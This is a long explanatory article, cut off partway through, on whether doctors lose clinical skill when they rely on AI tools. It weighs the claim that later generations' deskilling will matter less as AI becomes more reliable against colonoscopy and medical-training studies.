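# AI and clinical skill across generations of doctors: does losing a skill matter less as AI becomes more reliable?

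## What is the claim about successive generations of doctors?

Doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from writing visit notes to flagging suspicious areas on scans. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians early in 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72 percent used at least one AI application in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81 percent also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Much of this use is reading and paperwork. Thirty-nine percent used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024.

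A doctor who hands a task to a machine gets less practice at it, and skills tend to fade without practice. Some of these losses cause little concern. Electronic prescribing systems now calculate complicated chemotherapy doses, for example. In *Neverskilling*, an essay on medical training, the physician Samir Grover says he thinks most educators would not insist that every doctor still be able to do these calculations by hand, as long as the systems are robust and audited. Losing skill at diagnosis is harder to accept, because diagnosis is a central part of what doctors do.

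The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley suggested in *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine* (2019) that the first doctors to work with AI would lose less skill than later generations, but that the later generations' greater loss would matter less because AI would fail less often by then.

### How the argument runs

Sparrow and Hatherley grant that doctors have always lost skills as their tools improved, as a natural consequence of medical progress. They describe three kinds of loss. A doctor who could once do a task may become unable to do it for lack of practice. A new doctor may never learn it because medical schools have stopped teaching a skill that technology made redundant. The profession as a whole may lose the skill once nobody remembers how doctors did the task before the technology arrived. Individual doctors can practise again or look for someone to teach them,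 but once the whole profession has forgotten a skill, doctors have to work it out afresh.

Their practical worry assumes that doctors lose a skill only when they no longer need to use it regularly. If so, the loss doesn't harm patients while the AI works, and the remaining concern is what happens if it fails. They give the examples of a failed power supply and a system crash. How serious this concern is depends on how likely AI is to fail and for how long, how important and urgent the procedure is, and what alternatives remain for doctors who have lost the skill. A routine bowel screening examination can usually wait a week, but an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) from a patient with chest pain needs to be read urgently. Even then, a colleague nearby may still be able to read it without AI.

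Sparrow and Hatherley expect the balance of these considerations to shift over time. They say the first generation of doctors to work with AI is less likely to be deskilled than later ones, but AI will presumably become more reliable, "so it will matter less if doctors don't have the skills of previous generations".

The claim takes up only a few sentences in a broad survey of hopes and fears about medical AI. It is hedged with "presumably" and "likely" and has no data behind it, so it would be unfair to hold the pair to it as a forecast. It still deserves a close look because, if it is right, medical schools can phase out teaching a skill at roughly the pace at which AI improves.

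"Matter less" refers to the total harm across all patients. The claim is that AI will fail fewer patients, but when it does fail one, a doctor's lack of skill is as harmful to that patient as ever. "Unnecessary" is also ambiguous, because a doctor may stop practising a skill when the task no longer needs a human, or only when it no longer feels as if it does. A doctor who has stopped searching a screen closely because software usually marks the spot may still need to search it when the software misses something.

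### An older version from the control room

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same succession of generations 36 years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She reported a concern that the automated systems of the day, monitored by people who had once run the process by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, early automation's good record was partly due to people who had learned the job before the automation came. The same caution applies to any safety record a medical AI system builds up under the supervision of doctors who trained without AI.

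Bainbridge expected the later operators to be weaker because people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and how quickly they recall it depends on how often they have needed it. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it.

So far this agrees with Sparrow and Hatherley, but Bainbridge was more pessimistic about the first generation. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and takes over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also drew a very different lesson from reliability, which was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Frequent alarms give operators practice during the working day, but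 when alarms are rare they have to get that practice some other way.

Both lessons could be true at once. As failures become rarer, people need the skill less often, but keeping it takes more effort. Neither the 1983 paper nor the 2019 paper gives the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger.

### Three cohorts at one examination

Colonoscopy makes the generations easier to picture. A doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software now analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Grover reports that trials of such software have often found relative gains in detection of 20 percent or more.

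Doctors in the pre-AI cohort, the "first generation" of the 2019 claim, learned to search the bowel without AI and began working with the AI's boxes later. If their unaided performance (how well they search with the AI switched off) gets worse, that is deskilling, the loss of a skill they once had.

The transition cohort is training now or will be soon. Its members do some colonoscopies with the software and some without, while the software still misses growths and draws boxes around harmless folds fairly often. They do fewer searches unaided than their teachers did, but they see the software make mistakes, sometimes with a senior colleague beside them who can explain what it missed.

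Doctors in the AI-trained cohort have had AI detection since they began training. Grover describes a trainee who does nearly all early colonoscopies with detection switched on. Such a trainee may never develop a systematic search pattern, since the device appears to provide one, and may rely on the software's cues to judge whether they have inspected the bowel wall properly. This is called never-skilling, meaning that the skill does not form because AI did the work during training. Grover concedes that no definitive data yet show how such trainees differ from those who learned without AI.

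A third kind of damage is mis-skilling, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use*, define as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through AI errors or bias. A trainee who sees the software fail to flag one type of flat growth, month after month, may conclude that such growths are harmless. Experienced doctors can pick up errors this way too. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes the process as faulty output influencing a clinician's later reasoning.

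*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different term, "upskilling inhibition", for fewer chances to acquire new or advanced skills, especially among trainees. Whichever term is used, the claim that later generations will be more deskilled is mostly about never-skilling, since nobody can lose a skill they never had. The distinction matters in practice because a deskilled doctor has done the job well at least once and may recognise that something is missing, while someone who never learned has no such memory to go by.

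A doctor's cohort also depends on the task. A radiologist might belong to the pre-AI cohort for chest X-rays and the transition cohort for a kind of scan that arrived later.

The 2019 claim compares the first generation with those that follow and does not treat the transition cohort separately. Doctors worry more about this group's skills than about their own. In the American Medical Association survey, 88 percent expressed at least mild concern about skill loss. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about current medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), but only 28 percent felt that way about themselves. That concern about themselves was more common among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35 percent) than among those with more than thirty (21 percent). The physician Rachael Bedard makes the same distinction between practicing doctors and trainees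 in *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026).

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reported a larger figure, with 77 percent of US physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figure comes from a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, whose summary, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, gives it as the share of doctors concerned about "deskilling". That wording does not specify whose skills they were worried about, and the medical association's results suggest that much of the worry is about other people's. All of these figures measure opinion and are not evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

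### What counts as a failure

"AI will get better" can mean two things, and the argument depends on only one of them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), an economic model of how much human skill a firm should keep in reserve, separates capability from reliability. Capability is how good the system's output is when it works as intended, and reliability is how often it works as intended. Detection software that learns to pick out smaller adenomas becomes more capable, but it may be no more reliable if it still freezes, or goes wrong whenever a hospital installs a new make of camera.

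Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. They studied AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, so their measurements do not transfer directly to a bowel camera. The distinction between capability and reliability still applies, though. Sparrow and Hatherley's argument depends on AI becoming more reliable, and impressive results on diagnostic tests are mostly evidence of capability.

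Failures also come in two kinds. An outage is obvious to everyone because the screen is blank or the boxes have gone. A silent error is a wrong output that looks like a right one. For example, the software may leave an adenoma unmarked, so the picture looks the same as when there is nothing to find, or it may put a box around a harmless fold. Greengrass describes matching mistakes by clinicians. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, the clinician follows the system's bad advice instead of making the correct judgement they would otherwise have made. Both result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

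When an AI system stops working, the doctor knows it and can fall back on old skills, call a colleague or postpone. A silent error is harder to handle because the doctor has to notice it first, and noticing a missed growth takes much the same skill as finding one. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can hide a failure until it is beyond control, and she asked for systems that "fail obviously".

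In their 2019 passage about generations of doctors, Sparrow and Hatherley treat AI as either available or not. They consider only outages there, even though they discuss silent errors just before it. Their example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave overdoses to six patients. Its operators had come to trust the machine over their own expertise and disregarded troubling clinical signs. Sparrow and Hatherley also write that deskilling makes automation bias worse.

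### Five assumptions

The failure rate, *f*, is the share of cases in which the AI has an outage or makes a silent error. The rescue rate, *r*, is the share of those failures that the doctor notices and handles correctly. The share of all cases with a failure that the doctor misses or mishandles is therefore *f* × (1 − *r*).

The claim that the loss will matter less rests on five assumptions:

- (A) The first generation keeps its skill. Sparrow and Hatherley say only that it is "less likely" to lose it, but the reassuring picture needs more than that, because these doctors are supposed to provide cover during the years when AI fails most.
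- (B) Later generations build less skill. If AI proved to be a good enough teacher, there would be no growing loss to excuse.
- (C) AI keeps getting more reliable whatever happens to human skill. This could fail if skilled doctors are among the people who find and report the errors. A rising average could also hide rare failures that strike everywhere at once, where most hospitals depend on a single system.
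- (D) Rarer failures outweigh doctors' weaker ability to handle them. In symbols, *f* has to fall by a larger factor than (1 − *r*) rises. If failures become ten times rarer, but the share that doctors miss goes from one in ten to all of them, patients are no safer than before.
- (E) The skill is valuable only as a backup. Sparrow and Hatherley do not believe this themselves. They go straight on to skills that may be worth exercising for their own sake, and they offer the generational claim only as an answer to the practical worry.

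The argument depends on some of the five premises more than others. If (B) is false, the conclusion is unnecessary, which would be good news. If (A) is false, later doctors may still be safe, but the early years of medical AI are more dangerous than they look. The practical conclusion depends on (C) and (D), which are also the most sensitive to timing. Both could hold over fifty years and still fail for the transition cohort, whose members may have less skill than their teachers while working with AI that is not yet reliable enough to make up the difference.

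## Do experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI?

To test assumption (A), that the first generation keeps its skill, researchers must measure how well the pre-AI cohort performs unaided after working with AI for a while. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where the ADR gives each doctor a score and the software is easy to switch off. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

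### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of 19 doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. These doctors clearly belong to the pre-AI cohort, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared those unaided procedures with the ones from the three months before the installation. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

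Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate of 28.4 percent. After they had started using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients when working without it, a rate of 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

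On days when the software was on, the ADR was 25.3 percent (186 of 734). This was lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. The doctors may have become worse at searching, with the software making up about half of the loss. Or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the ADR both with and without the software, and the software would still add a little. An earlier randomised trial of the same device found that it raised the ADR by about a fifth. If it did the same here, 25.3 percent with AI implies about 21 percent without it, which is close to what the doctors achieved. The AI-assisted rate therefore fits both explanations equally well.

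The secondary outcomes are less alarming than the main result. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that carry the most risk, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. The doctors found cancer in six patients before AI and eight after.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That seems too strong for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the ADR. The argument is stronger for advanced adenomas, but there were only around 50 in the first period and 40 in the second. Advanced growths also tend to be easier to see, so a doctor searching less carefully would probably miss small ones first.

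In the same study, among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before AI and 1.92 after. If they had begun to overlook a fifth of all adenomas, they would still have found at least one in most patients who had several, but fewer in each. The nearly unchanged average therefore fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the doctors, but the confidence interval is far too wide to settle the matter.

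### Why the comparison is open to doubt

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck and by the treatment. This comparison grouped patients by whether they were seen before or after AI arrived, so its effect is mixed up with anything else that changed at the four centres around December 2021. After AI arrived, the trial randomly assigned days to AI or no AI, but this only helps with comparisons within that period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the unaided patients in that period were randomly allocated.

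Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopy. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this extra work alone might explain the fall, because busier doctors have less time and get tired. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible confounder.

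Some evidence from Canada counts against simple fatigue as the explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day. Without AI, the ADR was 39.4 percent in the first three procedures and 40.9 percent in later ones. With AI, it fell from 49.9 percent to 39.9 percent. Doctors working without AI therefore maintained their detection rate through the day, although a long day isn't the same as three months of higher volume.

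The waiting list may also have meant that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62), and adenomas become much more common with age. The group also included more patients under sedation and more men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues point out that these two differences would normally increase detection. After they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), almost exactly the same as before the adjustment.

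The patient characteristics in the researchers' model explain hardly any of the fall, so a critic has to appeal to characteristics that they did not measure well, such as age and the reason for the examination. The researchers sorted patients into only two age bands, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35 percent of patients before AI and 40 percent after. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

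The study also lacks withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. This is a serious gap because doctors who hurry find less, and the times could have shown whether the doctors had started to spend less time looking. The researchers worked from past records and acknowledge the omission as a limitation.

The fall was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their combined ADR dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. ADR also fell most at the centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why the best centres fell most, but it explains the overall fall less well, since the centres were included because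 they had joined a trial, not because their ADRs had been high.

In December 2025 the journal published several letters about the study. In their reply, published with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. In the original paper, they had defended the short time window by arguing that such established skills should not drift much in a few months for other reasons, so a sudden change points to something new. However, AI was not the only thing that changed that winter.

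Budzyń and colleagues also inferred that many trials of detection software may exaggerate how much AI helps. In these trials, the same doctors work both with and without the software, so the comparison is skewed if using AI makes them worse on the days without it. An American study provides a partial check. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, describe giving the devices to randomly selected hospitals in the Veterans Health Administration. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not use it, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Doctors at hospitals without the software can hardly have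 lost skill by using it, so at least some of the benefit of AI is real, though the earlier trials may still have overstated its size.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics, who did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then with it removed altogether, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Yuichi Mori was also one of the Polish study's researchers.

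The researchers had expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last after they removed the AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type, including adenomas) of 5 millimetres or more. The Norwegian quality registry uses this figure as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

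| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors found clearly more while the AI was on, but the improvement did not reliably last once it was off. Their raw rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but the odds ratio is almost exactly 1 because the statistical model compares doctors with their own earlier results. The three doctors with the highest starting rates did 71 percent of the group's procedures in the last phase, up from 41 percent in the first, which pulled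 the raw average up.

A finding of "no significant change" can still be consistent with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the interval is compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23 to 31 percent, compared with 28.3 percent at the start. If the two measures are comparable, that rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall of two to five points, which would also fit the Polish interval. For the inexperienced group, the range is about 27 to 39 percent. Three of its seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest change in that group.

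Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1 percent to 28.5 percent, and another's rose from 14.3 percent to 27.7 percent, although the second doctor did only 47 procedures in the last phase. With samples this small, most of the variation could be noise.

The study was less likely to detect a loss of skill than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so it is not clear that they ever relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software, and report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the software have little reason to stop searching. Second, the study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. Critics of detection software say that most of the extra growths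 it finds are very small, and the Polish doctors' detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. If AI use mainly makes doctors less careful about tiny adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have detected it. That loss would also be less harmful, since very small growths rarely turn into cancer.

The doctors labelled "inexperienced" had already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and they did the whole first phase without AI. For this task they are junior members of the pre-AI cohort, so their results are weak evidence about people who have had the software since their first day of training. They were also still learning. Their last phase came, on average, about a year and a half after their first, and ordinary improvement in between could have hidden some loss caused by AI. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't separate the two effects.

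### Three years of mixed practice in Japan

A longer study points in the same direction as the Norwegian one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the doctors switched between working with and without AI, as those in Poland did. After matching patients on recorded characteristics, the researchers compared 2,356 AI-assisted colonoscopies with the same number done without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors.

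The researchers tracked detection with a running total that goes up or down with each procedure, so a lasting change in performance shows up as a change in slope. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors whose ADR was at least 25 percent before AI continued to improve in their unaided procedures, while those who started below 25 percent showed no significant change.

This result is reassuring about whether doctors gradually lose skill, but the study was not randomised. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, as Pedersen and colleagues point out.

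In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, large enough that doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them, and that the gap more likely reflects unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, but if the matching failed to even out something as important as cancer, readers should be cautious about the study's reassuring results as well.

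Okumura also suggests in the reply that practice with AI may have improved the doctors' unaided searching. Okumura cites the Polish study and a retrospective study of AI's benefits and drawbacks by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues (2025), and says that recent studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to support definitive conclusions. This fairly describes the three studies above. One found a decline within months among doctors who were still using AI, one found no clear change after AI was removed, and one found no decline over years of mixed use.

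There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' reasoning, based on a search of four databases up to August 2026. It covers mammography and open-ended diagnosis as well as colonoscopy, but its only direct evidence on unaided skill after AI use is the Polish study. Sánchez chose studies selectively and missed the Norwegian trial, so the review may have missed other studies too. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, the specialists who perform the scans. Lenharo wrote in July 2026 that evidence suggests AI-driven deskilling is starting to happen in medicine. That claim is somewhat stronger than the colonoscopy studies support for experienced doctors.

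### Less effort or less ability?

The Polish doctors had almost three decades of experience and were still doing nearly half of their procedures without AI. Even if the fall in their detection rate was real and AI caused it, it is strange that the rate dropped by a fifth within about three months. Osmani doubted that a true loss of skill could happen so quickly, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who get used to relying on a system's recommendations become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it.

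Some experimental evidence supports this. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when detection software was running. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. But Zhou notes that the experiment measured behaviour while the AI was on, so it does not show that the habit persists once the AI is off. A mammography study, also cited by Budzyń and colleagues, comes a little closer to showing that, because readers detected less when they merely expected AI support.

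Studies outside medicine have found that people perform worse unaided soon after using AI, much too soon for them to have forgotten the skill. *Borrowed or kept?* reports an experiment in which people did a single writing session with or without AI. Twenty minutes later, those told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse unaided than people who had not used it. Those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did no worse than the people who had not used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar work by Liu and colleagues in mathematics and reading, where a short period of AI help left people less persistent and less accurate straight afterwards. The people in these studies had presumably stopped trying as hard, or had never properly engaged with the problem.

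Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more charitable possibility, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors turn their attention to other parts. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might spend more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. If this happened in Poland, some other part of the doctors' work should have improved, but the study didn't record how thoroughly they exposed the bowel wall.

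A drop in effort can appear within days and should reverse soon after the AI goes away or somebody shows the doctor their own unaided results, whereas a loss of ability should develop gradually, get worse with longer use and reverse only with practice. The studies so far fit a drop in effort better. The fall in the Polish study was quick, and the Japanese study found no steady decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would explain why they found no clear loss themselves. Their last phase also averaged results over several months, so they could have missed a brief dip at the start of it. This evidence is indirect, since no study has followed the same doctors through a fall and a recovery.

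Reduced effort is less serious for the profession than lost skill, because doctors can regain their old performance without retraining, but it may be just as bad for the patient being examined. The Polish doctors could see that the software was off, and they still found less. If the cause was a habit of looking less closely, noticing an outage is not enough to break it, at least not immediately. The rescue rate then falls for both outages and silent errors, even though the doctor still has the skill.

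The studies so far are hardly a fair test of the second pattern, slow loss of ability. In Poland and Japan, the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, and in Norway the experienced doctors used it for only about 180 procedures each. All of them were in effect getting the regular unaided practice that people recommend as a remedy for deskilling. Doctors get no such practice in a hospital that leaves the software on. Assumption (A) therefore looks reasonable for experienced doctors who use AI part of the time, apart from a possible lapse in attention. There is no evidence yet either way for those who will use it in every procedure for the next ten years.

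## Do doctors who train with AI fail to build the skill?

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had all learned to search the bowel before they used the software. Assumption (B) is that doctors who use AI while they are still learning will end up less skilled than their teachers. There are good reasons to expect this, but AI can also teach, so they could end up more skilled.

### How a doctor learns to diagnose

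A medical student who sees a patient with chest pain has to condense the history, examination and test results into a short statement of the problem, such as a 60-year-old smoker with sudden pain that gets worse on breathing in. The student then thinks of possible causes, weighs each against the evidence and commits to one. Later, a senior doctor, a scan or the course of the illness shows whether the student was right. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, explain that repeated cases build "illness scripts", organised knowledge of how a disease usually presents. Beginners reason step by step, whereas doctors with good scripts recognise common patterns quickly and return to slow reasoning when a case doesn't fit.

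*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists the ingredients of the skill as "repeated problem-solving, cognitive friction, and corrective feedback". The friction includes being wrong, as in an example that Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran gave in the Guardian. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported their example in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out and learn from the omissions, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and immediately get a nearly perfect list that includes diagnoses they had never considered. The patient may well be better off, but the trainee doesn't learn which diagnoses they would have missed.

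AI can take over almost any of these steps. A chatbot can write the problem statement from the raw notes, or list possible diagnoses so that the trainee doesn't have to recall them. Wei and Wang worry that students will get used to reading good answers without learning to produce them from incomplete information. AI has the most to offer in giving feedback, because ordinary training provides it unevenly. A trainee who sends a patient home from the emergency department often never hears what happened next, whereas software could comment on every case. Much therefore depends on whether trainees commit to an answer before they see the AI's. If they do, the AI's answer serves as feedback instead of replacing their attempt.

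Detection software in colonoscopy is harder to classify, because it draws a box around a growth as soon as the growth comes into view. A trainee who would have missed the growth learns something from the box, while one who would have spotted it a second later loses a little practice. Most trainees will experience both, and only measurement can show which matters more.

### The argument for never-skilling

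Ke, Liu and colleagues argue in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (2026), a Perspective article in Nature Medicine, that doctors who train with AI may fail to build clinical skills. According to a news article from the publisher JMIR, one way they propose this could happen is "competency acquisition failure", in which the AI supplies the answers.

They also describe "false proficiency", which the training company OnlineMedEd summarises as competence that collapses without AI. The usual checks on a trainee's progress would miss it, because supervisors look at notes, case logs and results, all of which the trainee may have produced with AI. A study by Biscaglia and colleagues, cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), shows how this could happen. Detection software brought trainees' ADR to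 38 percent, close to the experts' 40 percent. That is good for patients, but the 38 percent measures the trainee and the software together, so a hospital that used it to certify the trainee would not know what the trainee could do alone.

Ke and colleagues place the danger mainly in early training. Greengrass notes that they draw on the "expertise reversal effect", the finding that guidance which helps beginners can become redundant or even disruptive once they have built up the relevant knowledge. By itself, this effect supports giving beginners more help. The argument that AI causes never-skilling also requires that AI output often replaces thinking rather than guiding it. That is plausible when a chatbot gives a finished list of diagnoses, but less obvious when AI draws a box around a growth that the trainee then has to examine.

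The article is an argument and doesn't report a new study of trainees. Monnerat, a deputy editor of The Lancet, writes in the summary *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking and that the effect depends on how and when teachers introduce AI. Grover is more confident, writing that never-skilling "certainly will happen" to learners who have only ever worked with AI.

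### Trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI

The study that comes closest to testing whether training with AI keeps doctors from building the skill found the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues, working in Kraków, followed six doctors who had just finished their colonoscopy training, which required at least 500 supervised procedures. Three had trained with AI detection software and three without. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor then did without AI.

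Doctors who had trained with AI had an ADR of 35.5 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The reported difference was 5.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions (growths without a stalk) in 12.5 percent of patients, compared with 7.1 percent for the others. The rates for advanced adenomas were close, at 5.1 and 4.6 percent, but more than a quarter of those data were missing.

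The doctors who had trained with AI also took longer to inspect the bowel, about nine minutes compared with eight. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training taught them to look carefully. If so, they learned to be patient as well as to recognize adenomas, and Grover's fear that trainees with AI will never learn to search properly looks too pessimistic. However, inspection times were missing for 38 percent of the procedures.

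The narrow confidence interval is misleading because it accounts only for chance differences between patients. Doctors also differ in talent and care, and each group here had only three. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the seven inexperienced doctors' detection rates ranged from 22 to 46 percent before any of them had used the study's software. Some of that spread comes from small samples and different patients. After allowing for the sample sizes, the standard deviation between doctors is still about 7 percentage points. If the doctors in Kraków varied as much, the detection rates of two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by five points or more roughly a third of the time.

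The study was also retrospective, and doctors were not assigned to the groups at random, so those who trained with AI may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the software. Averaging over 1,000 procedures could hide a poor start, because a doctor who struggled for the first fifty colonoscopies without AI and then caught up would still have a good average.

Still, these three doctors found adenomas in more than a third of their patients, which they probably would not have done if training with AI had left them unable to search for themselves. Severe never-skilling is therefore not inevitable, at least when trainees do hundreds of procedures with a supervisor in the room. The study is much weaker evidence that training with AI makes doctors better endoscopists, and the inexperienced doctors in Norway showed no clear lasting gain.

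### Better results with AI are not evidence of learning

Many other studies of trainees measure only how well they perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials and found the improvement its title describes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a study by Rudie and colleagues in which trainees reading brain scans were more likely to reach the correct diagnosis with AI (55 percent) than without it (30 percent). Neither result shows how well the trainees would perform once the AI was removed.

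The same problem affects *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025). Eight radiology residents in Brescia scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, giving each of six lung regions a score from 0 to 3. They had no AI for 50 images, could click a button to see the AI's scores for another 50, and saw the AI's scores from the start for the other 50. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's help in 70 percent of cases.

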